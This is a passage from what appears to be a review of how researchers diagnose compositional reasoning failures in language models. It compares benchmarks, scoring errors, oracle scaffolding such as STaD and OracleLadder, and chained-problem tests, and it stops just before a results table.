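Some gains come from better answer extraction, not better reasoning. Many evaluators in 2022 found a model's answer by searching its output for the words "answer is". Khot and colleagues show one solution that ends by calculating that a man needs "4 * 30 / 15 = 8 packs of gum", which is correct but doesn't contain the phrase. When they used a second call to GPT-3 to extract the answer instead, accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on 300 GSM8K problems, and from 78% to 95% on 200 problems from an easier benchmark. The GSM8K gain is almost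 ten times the advantage of least-to-most prompting in the table.

Part of a prompting method's gain can also come from a tool. Dua and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on questions about short passages. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 27.6. Successive prompting scored 31.9 with a calculator and 29.9 without one, so the calculator contributed nearly half of the gain.

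An average also doesn't show which problems changed. If a new prompt raises accuracy from 60 to 70 problems out of 100, the model may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or gained thirty and lost twenty. The second case would suggest that the prompt changes how the model works in general rather than just repairing a faulty step.

### What the original papers did check

Wei and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers to GSM8K problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. All but two of the right answers had sound reasoning. Of the wrong answers, 46% were nearly correct, with minor errors such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence. For PaLM, they also checked whether a larger version fixed the errors of a smaller one, the kind of item-by-item comparison that a study of prompts needs.

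"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested other explanations for the gain from writing out reasoning steps. In separate tests, the model wrote only an equation, wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, or gave its reasoning after the answer. None of these helped much on GSM8K. So neither the extra text nor recalling relevant knowledge explains the gain, and the model seems to need the steps in words before it answers. These results are good evidence about why the method works overall, but they don't show which step it repairs.

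Khot and colleagues tested whether sub-tasks need separate calls or whether spelling out the steps is enough. Their task was to join the letters at a given position in several words. They wrote chain-of-thought examples containing every step of their decomposition, and separate prompts still did better. They had also noticed that text-davinci-002, another GPT-3 model, struggled to pick out a letter by position even when that was the whole task, so they divided that step further. They give no score for this test of a single step. All the remaining errors in their method occurred in carrying out sub-tasks, such as giving "c" as the third letter of "Nancy".

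Dua and colleagues replaced the part of the system that writes sub-questions and the part that answers them, one at a time.

| | Prompted answering | Fine-tuned answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted question-writing | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned question-writing | 31.4 | 51.3 |

The researchers conclude that answering was the bottleneck, since better question-writing added only 0.6 points to the prompted system. But the same improvement added 11 points once the answering was better. The failures can't be cleanly assigned to one part or the other, because good questions help only a system that can answer them. Replacing the prompted parts with fine-tuned ones also changed the model as well as the training.

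Their hand check shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a method reasons. One question was whether Korean immigrants left the port of Chemulpo or Veracruz first. The prompted model generated the sub-question of whether "Chemulpo is greater than Veracruz" and still gave the right port. The fine-tuned version used a sensible decomposition, looking up the two dates, but it found 1905 for both and chose the wrong port. Among 50 right answers from the prompted system, 12% had a faulty decomposition, usually because the model had just repeated the original question.

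All four papers look at errors in some way, but none systematically counts the problems that failed under one prompt and succeeded under another because the intended step was now right. Zhou and colleagues print five questions that only least-to-most prompting solved, but five chosen examples can't show how common such repairs are. None of the four papers tests a decomposition that doesn't fit the problem.

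### Wrong and irrelevant examples

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether worked examples teach a model how to reason or only show it what a solution should look like. They did this by putting bad reasoning in the examples. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The altered solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. The researchers ran text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

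| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning about the same problem | 39.5% |
| Correct reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning unrelated to the problem | 11.0% |

When the examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, the model kept 81% of the accuracy it reached with correct examples, and 73% of the gain over examples that gave only answers. When its final answer was right, the steps it wrote were almost always valid, even though those in the prompt were not. So the examples seem to have worked mostly by getting the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, which it could already do. A few months later, *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reported that invalid examples barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

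Wang, Min and colleagues also measured much of what the four method papers left out. The share of necessary intermediate numbers that the model derived fell only from 43.9% to 39.8% with invalid examples. The two prompts led to different results on 196 problems. Valid examples did better on 134 of these and worse on 62, for a net difference of nine points in accuracy, which makes it hard to say that valid examples repair one particular step.

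Irrelevant examples differ from an irrelevant decomposition. To test whether a plan's content matters, an evaluator has to give the model either sub-questions that don't fit the problem or a generic plan, a control that Wang and colleagues include in OracleLadder.

### Two-hop questions across languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, come closer to a diagnosis because they test models on each whole question and on its sub-questions. The Shirley Temple question comes from their study. They started with English questions that need two to four documents and discarded any that the models could answer with a document missing. This left 1,312 questions, of which 803 were two-hop. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translations and gave them average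 ratings between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 3.

Both documents are needed to answer the question, but the language of the one containing the answer mattered more. F1 fell by an average of 0.83 points across four models when only the document with the linking fact (here, the actress's name) was in a different language from the question. It fell by 8.49 points when only the document with the answer was in a different language. This second drop ranged from 2.79 points for Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, to 13.43 for the smaller Aya-Expanse-8B.

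One possible explanation is that the first step is easy, and another is that models can get the answer without completing that step. Meng and colleagues therefore asked Gemma the sub-questions separately, such as who played Corliss Archer and what post Shirley Temple held. The table gives two kinds of mismatch. "Same" means both documents were in the language of the question, and "mixed" means at least one was not.

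| Language of question | Name wrong, as share of right final answers: same / mixed | Both sub-answers right, as share of wrong final answers: same / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% / 12% | 14% / 11% |
| French | 19% / 23% | 16% / 10% |
| Russian | 12% / 15% | 3% / 5% |
| Arabic | 10% / 25% | 17% / 10% |
| Chinese | 16% / 33% | 18% / 8% |

The name column counts cases in which the model got the other sub-question right. With mixed languages, for 33% of the Chinese questions it answered correctly, the model couldn't supply the linking fact when asked for it directly. The last column shows composition failures, which reached 18% of wrong answers for Chinese when the documents were entirely in Chinese. That figure can't be compared with the 33%, which is a share of right answers and comes from the mixed-language setting. With mixed languages, composition failures made up only 5% to 11% of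 wrong answers. Other errors may have become more common, so the lower share doesn't mean that the model combined facts better across languages.

Meng and colleagues then investigated how a model could answer correctly without giving the linking fact. They removed pieces of the text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The document containing the name accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and in most comparisons its share was higher when the model had failed to give the name than when it had got everything right. So the model apparently used the name even when it could not give it. Adding documents on similar topics hurt performance more than adding unrelated ones.

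Scoring may explain some of these cases instead. Gemma more often answered in the wrong language when Arabic, Chinese or Russian questions came with foreign-language documents, and a correct name in the wrong script could count as an error. Meng and colleagues call the cases "unfaithful", but comparing answers to separate questions doesn't test whether a written chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

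To fix composition failures, they tried telling the model to "think step-by-step", so that it wrote its own reasoning, and separately tried supplying the sub-questions. With supplied sub-questions, the model answered the first, its answer went into the second, and a final prompt showed both sub-questions and answers alongside the original question. This raised average F1 on these failures from 7.16 to 39.77, while self-written reasoning helped less. Supplying the sub-questions also improved results on the full set in all five languages.

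This suggests that the model could answer the right sub-questions but didn't reliably pose them for itself. Meng and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's own reasoning may depart from the steps the question requires. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because the answer to the second sub-question is also the final answer. In the last prompt, the model could read "Chief of Protocol" next to the original question and repeat it, so the remedy mostly removed the need to combine anything.

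It is odd, then, that F1 stopped near 40, and that replacing the model's sub-answers with the correct ones made little difference on these items. Wording may be part of the reason. Temple was also ambassador to Ghana and Czechoslovakia, so a model could name a government position she really held and still score badly.

The model had already failed every item in the test, so almost any new prompt could be expected to produce a few correct answers. Telling the model to think step by step on the same items gives a useful comparison, but Meng and colleagues did not try irrelevant sub-questions. They present the supplied sub-questions as a diagnostic upper bound, not a practical method, because someone has to write them.

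### When a repair shows the cause

The 2022 methods were meant to solve tasks, which they could do without anyone knowing exactly why they worked. Khot and colleagues add that a modular system makes faults easier to find, because an engineer can test one handler alone, replace it, and see whether the whole system improves. Wei and colleagues point out that an ordinary prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails with one prompt but succeeds with another, it did not lack the ability altogether, unless the second prompt supplied what was missing.

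A repair can also be evidence about the cause of a failure, as in the last-letter task. In the five failed chains of thought that Zhou and colleagues print, the model names every last letter correctly but joins them wrongly, for instance turning n, e, s, n into "ness". Least-to-most prompting has the model add one letter at a time to the string it has already built, and accuracy on 12-word lists more than doubled. This change addresses the error seen in those chains, so the model very probably failed at joining letters. Most of the remaining errors were of the same type. In a sample of 20 failures on 12-word lists, 19 involved a dropped or added letter and one involved a wrong last letter.

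We would learn much less from the rise in accuracy without that look at the errors. If Khot and colleagues had introduced better answer extraction together with a new way of splitting problems, the 14-point gain from extraction could easily have been mistaken for better reasoning. Most prompting methods change several things at once, including the examples, the number of calls, the amount of text and the tools.

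Zhou and colleagues report that the model could eventually solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition. This is their most direct claim about cause, and it would place the difficulty in planning. It is also the hardest to assess, because they don't give a count or say how many attempts the model needed. A person who knows the solution can also do some of the work while writing the questions. For example, someone who asks how many of the 16 eggs are left after Janet uses 7 has given the model a plan, but has also already added up the eggs she uses.

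## Testing the parts and the whole separately

When a model fails a two-step question, an evaluator can ask each step as its own question. If the model gets both steps right, it probably didn't fail because it lacked a sub-skill. The comparison works best when each two-step question is matched with its own steps, because average scores on the steps don't show which two-step questions the model should have been able to answer.

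*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 180 test questions that each combine a choice based on everyday knowledge with one arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage contains one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. The whole question asks how many items go into the cabinet, and the answer is five. One part asks which kinds of item go in, without giving the numbers. The other part names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower as the items to store and asks how many that makes.

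The 16 open models reported in detail, which have 3 to 141 billion parameters, got both parts right on 80% of questions on average but the whole right on only 51%. About three quarters of their wrong answers were composition failures. Llama 3.3 70B got the whole right most often, on 73% of questions, but it got both parts right on 90%. People without special training got both parts right on 79% of questions and the whole right on 83%, although different people answered the parts and the whole.

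Having two steps was not enough to cause the gap. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the same models had an average gap of less than one percentage point. On Bamboogle, which requires two facts, they got both parts right on 53% of questions and the whole question right on 52%. Length also explains little of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added the numbers to the question about which items to choose, most models did worse, but not nearly as badly as on the whole question. The 2,048-token output limit could have cut off some reasoning models' answers, but non-reasoning models had a gap of about the same size.

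The separate questions may contain hints that the whole question lacks. Another example asks how many square metres of floor a person mops, and describes a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom. A model that adds the two areas may well have learned that people don't mop carpet. A separate question about which floors to mop shows that there is a choice to make, but in the whole question the model has to identify that choice without a hint. Some of these failures may therefore come from missing a step rather than from combining two results badly.

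All such tests share this weakness. They can show that knowing the parts is not enough, but not why. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues mathematically that even perfect accuracy on the parts does not rule out failure on the whole, because a model partway through a long problem faces situations that the separate questions never test.

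### Pairs of school problems

In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues built 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to the first problem becomes a number, X, in the second. In the first problem of one pair, a third of 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so there are six female Scottish unicorns and X is 6. In the second, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

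Each model answered the first questions alone, the second questions with X filled in, and the pairs. If S₁ and S₂ are its accuracies on the two sets of single questions, the gap is

gap = accuracy on pairs − S₁ × S₂.

A negative gap means that the model fell short of the product baseline.

Most models did worse on the pairs than the formula predicts, and cheaper models fell furthest short. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90% on GSM8K, and their larger versions cost 25 to 35 times as much. Across four model families, the cheaper model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, solved more than 80% of the much harder MATH problems but fewer than 60% of these pairs. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar trend with size on their own tasks. The gap they measured shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for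 the largest, but it didn't shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Hosseini and colleagues checked several possible causes, including leaked test questions. If models had memorised these questions, changing a number in a question should lower their scores. Most models scored about the same on the changed questions, so leaks were probably not the main cause.

The second question distracted some models. They failed the first question in a pair even though they could solve it alone and it didn't depend on anything else. They tended to miss details such as "each" or "per month".

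Models' accuracy on the second problem hardly changed when an unrelated problem came first in the prompt, but it fell when the second problem needed the first one's answer, even on pairs where the model had found that answer. This comparison is more informative than the gap itself because the model reads two problems in both conditions. It shows that some of the loss comes from using an earlier result.

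A training experiment showed how the ordinary score can hide this weakness. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems and tested it after 50, 100 and 400 steps. Accuracy rose at first on both single problems and pairs, but between steps 100 and 400 it kept rising on single problems and fell on pairs. This happened whether people or the model itself had written the solutions. A developer who watched only the GSM8K score would have chosen the version that was worse at pairs.

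### Longer chains and reasoning models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. *Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) tested models including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on chains of up to ten GSM8K problems joined by conditions. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs a day if James runs 490 metres a week, and 16 otherwise. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres, so the ducks lay 16 eggs and Janet makes $18. The facts about James come after the facts about the eggs, so the model needs later facts to solve an earlier problem. Miner and colleagues call this backward chaining. In forward chaining, the model can solve the problems in the order in which they appear.

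| Model | One problem | Ten, forward | Ten, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.6% | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A model that solves 97.1% of individual problems should solve about 75% of chains of ten. GPT-4o scored well below that, especially on backward chains, while o1-preview lost comparatively little accuracy.

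Claude's forward scores look suspicious because they fell from 98.6% on one problem to 28.0% on two, then rose slightly to 30.2% on three. Compounding errors would not produce that pattern, but a scoring problem could. The scoring program checked for the answer to every problem in the chain, so it could reject a solution that correctly dismissed a condition without stating the exact number. Miner and colleagues found this in 3.75% of the GPT-4o and o1-preview errors they read, but they did not read Claude's.

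School problems had become too easy for reasoning models, so *R-HORIZON* (2025) links harder ones. Some come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is 809. The second problem uses a walking time in hours, defined as the first answer minus 805, which gives 4. A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The last column of the table below shows the product baseline, calculated from the accuracy on single problems.

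| Model and exam | One problem | Five linked problems | Expected for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

On the 2025 exam, both models solved fewer than half as many chains as expected. On the 2024 exam, Qwen3 solved about as many as expected, even though its accuracy on the single problems was about the same for both exams.

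Memorisation may explain some of this difference. The linked number always equals the number in the original problem, so a model that recognises a problem can fill in the number and repeat the published answer. The 2024 exam had been public for longer. Some smaller models answered the last problem in a chain correctly after getting an earlier one wrong, and the researchers suspect that the training data included the answers.

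Most errors in the chains were ordinary mistakes in solving one of the problems, and few occurred in passing a number to the next problem. Models also tended to use more of their reasoning on the early problems, and they often stopped before the end. But the links still mattered, since a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's outputs) did considerably worse on linked problems than on the same number of independent ones.

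Training this small model on single problems repeated the pattern Hosseini and colleagues had found, this time with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.6% on single MATH problems but fell from 11.8% to 8.4% on chains of eight. A version trained on chains of four scored 94.6% on single problems and 50.6% on chains of eight.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Even unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (October 2026), Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues selected tasks that a model had solved alone in all three attempts and put several of them into one prompt. A task that a model solves only 80% of the time would still pass this selection about half the time, so they measured single-task accuracy again in new runs.

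Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 percentage points lower when it had to answer ten questions in one prompt from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Scores didn't fall on tasks that required little reasoning.

When a prompt contained k tasks, the open models' reasoning for each one typically shrank to about k^(−0.54) of its length when the task was given alone, or about 29% for ten tasks. The proportion lost was roughly the same for all tasks, but those that needed long reasoning on their own were much more likely to fail. When Li and colleagues cut the reasoning short on single tasks, the models did worse on the same kinds of task. They did not analyse Claude's reasoning in this detail, so the explanation is less certain for Claude.

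If a model fails a chain of problems, it may have had trouble using one answer in the next problem, or it may have reasoned less about each problem than it would if given that problem alone. Comparing linked with unlinked problems, as Hosseini and colleagues did, helps to separate these causes.

### Composition Collapse and its two gates

A model can answer a sub-question correctly by luck, so in *Composition Collapse*, Yu and colleagues count a wrong answer as a composition failure only if the model meets two conditions, which they call gates. It must give each fact correctly under several wordings, and it must answer every sub-question correctly when asked separately.

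Yu and colleagues' main benchmark has 390 questions about dates, built from 79 historical facts. In the simplest questions, the model must say which of two events more than 50 years apart came first. In others, it must rank several events, say which happened after a given event, or pick the one that falls between two others. They call the number of events to compare the depth, which runs from 2 to 11. They count questions of depth 7, 9 and 11 together with those of depth 4, 6 and 8.

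The condition on facts removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question test. But without it, failure rates were only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, so unstable knowledge explained a fairly small part of the gap. The condition also excluded three models that had received only their initial training. They gave fewer than 15% of facts consistently, which left fewer than five usable questions at any depth.

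Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B failed 0% of the usable questions at depth two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%, although the three models had similar shares of stable facts. Qwen2.5's failure rate rose to 70% at depth four, 79% at depth six and 81% at depth eight.

The type of question changes along with depth, so depth alone does not explain the jump from 12% to 70%. All the depth-two questions, and none of the deeper ones, compare two widely separated events. Question type made a large difference even at the same depth. At depth four, Qwen3-8B failed 5 of 13 questions about what came after an event, 7 of 17 about what came between two events, and 13 of 14 rankings. Four events can be ranked in 24 ways, and only one is right. Depth also undercounts the facts needed for some questions. Finding which of four events falls between two others takes six dates.

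### What the training runs changed

The three models differ in more than their training after the initial stage, so Yu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning on questions of chosen depths. The table shows composition failures among the questions that passed both gates.

| Depths used in training | Failures at depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
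|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Failures fell sharply at the depths used in training and much less at greater depths. The share of stable facts hardly changed, so the model had not improved just by learning more dates.

Supervised fine-tuning on questions of depths two and four did not work nearly as well. At depth four, the model failed 63.8% of questions after imitating answers alone and 76.9% after imitating written reasoning, which was worse than with no extra training. This comparison is better evidence about training methods than the one between DeepHermes and Qwen3, because the initial model and the data were the same.

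However, the improvements at trained depths may partly come from memorized answers. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions. The benchmark has exactly 120 questions at depths two and four, 210 when depth six is added, and 300 with depth eight. If Yu and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, it could have learned their answers. The results at untrained depths are safer evidence of a general improvement. After training on depths two and four, failures fell by about 19 points at depth six and 7 points at depth eight.

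They also applied the training to Llama 3 8B, which then failed 17.9% of questions at depth four. But they compared this result with that of the trained Qwen model, not with Llama's before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much Llama improved.

### How reliable the failure counts are

Qwen3 had only 17 usable questions at depth two, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 20%. DeepHermes had 19, and its true rate could be from 24% to 71%. At depth eight, Qwen3 had only 11 usable questions in the main results. Yu and colleagues give its failure rate at that depth as 100% in one place and 92.3% in another.

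They also tested the models on three side sets, and the differences between models change a lot from set to set.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, depth two | 0% | 12% | 47% |
| 360 short chains with widely known facts | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Harder short chains | 3% | 50% | 40% |
| Science and history | 21% | 27% | 24% |

Qwen3 did best on every set, but its lead over DeepHermes ranged from 3 to 47 points. DeepHermes did better than Qwen2.5 on two of the four sets. So the 47-point lead is not a good general estimate of how far apart these models are.

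The comparison between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation. Yu and colleagues present Qwen3-8B as a product of outcome-based reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues describe it as distilled from larger Qwen3 models that had been trained that way. If Li and colleagues are right, both models learned partly from other models' outputs.

Scoring errors inflated the failure rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer against the key, and one of the researchers checked 225 of those grades. Gemini had rejected about 43% of the answers that the researcher considered right. The rate was 76% for Qwen2.5 and 28% for DeepHermes. The researchers deliberately included many disputed cases in the sample, so the error rate over the whole benchmark is probably lower. But grading errors that vary this much between models can create a gap in their measured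 failure rates.

Yu and colleagues audited 251 apparent composition failures from two of the side sets and classified 28% as scoring or formatting errors. In OracleLadder, another test of parts and wholes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each model's apparent composition failures, and it flagged 22% to 29% as grading or formatting errors.

The true share in *Composition Collapse* may be higher than 28%, because some of the failures that passed the audit also look wrong. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3 answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which fits, but the answer key gives the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another asks what happened between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the key gives the French Revolution, which came before both.

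Yu and colleagues tried to rule out problems with recalling facts by supplying invented facts in the prompt. They report that Qwen2.5 failed 88.9% of the questions whose parts it had answered correctly. For a group of 33 questions about locations, they report an overall accuracy of 97%, which means one wrong answer, but they also list 11 failures among 12 of those questions. These figures can't both be right, so the experiment doesn't settle whether recall was part of the problem.

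### Too little room to reason

The standard prompt limited the model's reasoning to one to four short sentences. That is enough to compare two dates but leaves little space to recall eight and put them in order. A failure under this limit may show only that the model could not solve the whole problem in so few sentences.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on 122 questions for which it had stable knowledge of the facts. It got 26% right with the standard prompt, 20% when told to answer without reasoning, and 16% with a plain-text prompt, under which it declined to answer 46% of the questions. It gave the same answer under all three prompts for only 24 questions. When the researchers asked it to work step by step and doubled the output limit, its failure rate at depth four fell from 70% to 39%.

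Thinking mode helped Qwen3-8B more. With up to 16,000 tokens for thinking, it solved 13 of 18 questions that it had failed at depth four, 7 of 10 at depth six and 3 of 4 at depth eight, or 70% to 75% at each depth. These samples are small and include only questions the model had already failed, so the overall failure rates are better evidence. They fell from 57% to 29% at depth four and from 92% to 23% at depth eight. Most of the failures that the benchmark had attributed to an inability to combine facts therefore went away when the model could think before answering.

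Qwen3 improved most on rankings. Without thinking, it had failed nearly all of them at depth four, but with thinking it failed only 4% overall. It still failed 53% of the questions about what came after an event, which had been the easiest type at depth four without thinking. Longer reasoning may not fix whatever makes these questions hard, or some of them may be faulty. In the printed example, the model must choose which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215. Both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did, so if the answer key accepts only one, a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

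## Supplying plans and intermediate answers to see what help is enough

Oracle help can narrow down why a model fails a whole problem after correctly answering each of its parts separately. The evaluator keeps the problem fixed, gives the model more and more of the correct solution, and records the least help that leads to a right answer.

An intermediate answer often gives away part of the plan. Suppose a model solves the egg problem when told that 9 eggs are left, but not when told only that Janet uses 7. It may have failed at the subtraction, or it may have had the wrong plan, such as multiplying all 16 eggs by $2, and learned from the 9 what to multiply. To find out which, an evaluator can first give the plan without any answers.

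Some experiments supply a fixed amount of help. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the numbers for a running-total task so that the task tested only execution. Yu and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt to rule out failures of recall. Two evaluations from 2026, STaD and OracleLadder, vary the amount of help instead.

### The minimum scaffolding level

In STaD, An and colleagues at IBM Research use gpt-oss-120b as a teacher model to prepare the help. The teacher splits each question into two to seven steps and answers each one. It then rewrites the question several times, each time with one more answer filled in.

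In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the value of the house by 150%, and the question asks for his profit. With two intermediate answers filled in, the new version states that he spent $130,000 in total and that the value rose by $120,000. The model only has to add the $120,000 to the original $80,000 and subtract $130,000 to get $70,000.

Besides saving two calculations, this help makes clear whether the 150% applies to the purchase price or to the price plus repairs, which the original question leaves ambiguous. A model that read the question the other way would fail the original and pass the new version, even if it calculates percentages correctly.

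The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of supplied answers with which the model solves the problem. If k is 2, the model fails with no answers and with the first one, but succeeds with the first two. An and colleagues set k to −1 when the model fails even with every answer except the last. Each model had one attempt per level, always generating the most likely next token.

They tested six small models from 2024 and 2025 on date and time arithmetic, GSM8K and hard MATH problems, and kept only questions that the teacher solved at every level of help. This removed 42% of the hard MATH problems and made that set easier. Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4% on that set and by less than 2.5 points on the other two benchmarks.

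### Nearly equal scores, different needs

On date and time arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.8% and Granite-3.3-8B scored 32.5%, but they had trouble with different problems. In one group of problems, the model counts how many meetings fit into the times when two people are both free. In another, the model converts a time to a smaller unit, does two calculations and converts the result back. For example, someone who solves 2 puzzles in 15 minutes and 36 seconds would need 1 hour, 33 minutes and 36 seconds to solve 12.

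| | Qwen2.5-3B | Granite-3.3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings (65 problems): solved alone | 6% | 11% |
| Meetings: solved only with help | 71% | 82% |
| Meetings: never solved | 23% | 8% |
| Conversions (61 problems): solved alone | 46% | 21% |
| Conversions: solved only with help | 52% | 79% |
| Conversions: never solved | 2% | 0% |

Without help, Qwen was better at conversions and Granite was slightly better at meetings, which ordinary accuracy on each group of problems would also have shown. Providing help further showed that Granite could finish every conversion problem once it had enough intermediate answers, while Qwen never solved 15 of the 65 meeting problems, even with help.

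An and colleagues call such problems intractable for the model and suggest that they point to deeper difficulties, but at the highest level of help the model normally has no scheduling left to do. The problems ask for the answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and STaD counts writing the JSON as the last step. The step before it normally produces the number of possible meetings, so the question at that level already contains the answer.

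Formatting is an obvious possible cause, although the model that graded the answers had instructions to ignore differences in format. The rewritten question may also have been confusing. Llama-3.2-3B failed 59% of the conversion problems even at the highest level, which would be strange if the difficulty were converting times. An and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may come from the last step or from misunderstanding the question. The difference between 23% and 8% is therefore weak evidence about how well the two models reason about schedules.

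### What a higher level can mean

An and colleagues treat all the steps supplied up to the first success as a bottleneck. If a model solves the egg problem only when given both the 7 and the 9, they would place the bottleneck in addition and subtraction together. But the rest of the problem can be solved from the 9 without the 7, so the 9 alone may have been enough. The researchers accept that supplying answers cumulatively makes it harder to attribute the failure to a single skill. An evaluator could check by supplying the 9 without the 7.

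They also report that Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 44% of the time when given the answers about both overlapping times and meeting slots, and 22% of the time when given only those about overlapping times. They take this as a sign that the two skills interact. But the extra answers also leave less work to do, so the success rate could rise without any interaction.

More help tends to raise accuracy whatever the model's particular weakness. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models either the beginning of a worked solution or a complete solution with random words hidden. Average accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more of the solution, and the extra help had much the same effect as using a larger model. So if a weak model needs more help than a strong one, it may simply be weaker overall. When models were given the beginning of a solution, accuracy hardly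 rose until most of the solution was visible, so a high k could partly be due to early steps revealing little about the answer.

These are averages over many problems, and a smooth average can hide a sudden jump on each one. A model may still be missing one specific step in a given problem, but knowing the least help it needed isn't enough to prove that.

An and colleagues tested whether rewording alone explains the gains. For three models, they took the questions each had solved only with help and replaced the supplied answers with placeholders. The models then solved between 7.6% and 14.4% of these questions, so in most cases they needed the answers. But this control is almost too easy to pass, because a placeholder can make a question impossible to solve. The reworded house question, for example, omits the $50,000 for repairs, so nobody could work out the profit with a placeholder in place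 of the total. A fairer comparison would reword the original question without removing any information.

The value of k also depends on how the teacher splits the problem. An and colleagues split the egg problem into three steps in one place and five in another, where finding the 16 eggs at the start and finding the number left at the end are separate steps. A model that needs to be told the 9 would have k = 2 with the three-step split and k = 3 with the five-step split.

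With Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher instead, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks on date and time problems stayed the same. But Llama-3.1-8B's second most common bottleneck under the original teacher, combining unit conversion with arithmetic on durations (57 cases), dropped out of the top five.

Trying each level of help only once is another weakness. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gives results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles, with and without the puzzle authors' hints. On the 40 puzzles that had hints, removing them lowered the models' accuracy by 10.5 and 15.0 percentage points, so help still matters for models from late 2026. The other 215 puzzles had identical prompts in both runs. Overall accuracy on those changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. The least help a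 model needs is judged on one problem at a time, and such a judgment is much less reliable than an average.

### OracleLadder's five gaps

For each problem in OracleLadder, Wang and colleagues' teacher model, GPT-5.4, wrote a roadmap listing milestones with known answers. They separated the plan from the answers and gave models eight attempts at each level of help. A program checked the models' answers.

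One problem asks for the position of a point that moves in a straight line with constant acceleration a. The first milestone is to write an equation for the velocity, dv/dt = a. The second is to solve it, which gives v = at + v₀. The answer to the whole problem is s = ½at² + v₀t + s₀. A model first gets only the problem, then the problem with descriptions of the two milestones, and finally the problem with both the descriptions and the milestone answers. In a separate test, it must solve each milestone alone.

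A model passes this milestone test if it solves every milestone at least once in eight attempts. It solves the whole problem at a given level if at least one of eight attempts is right. These two results together place each problem the model can't solve without help into one of five groups. The table gives the number of problems in each group for two of the six models.

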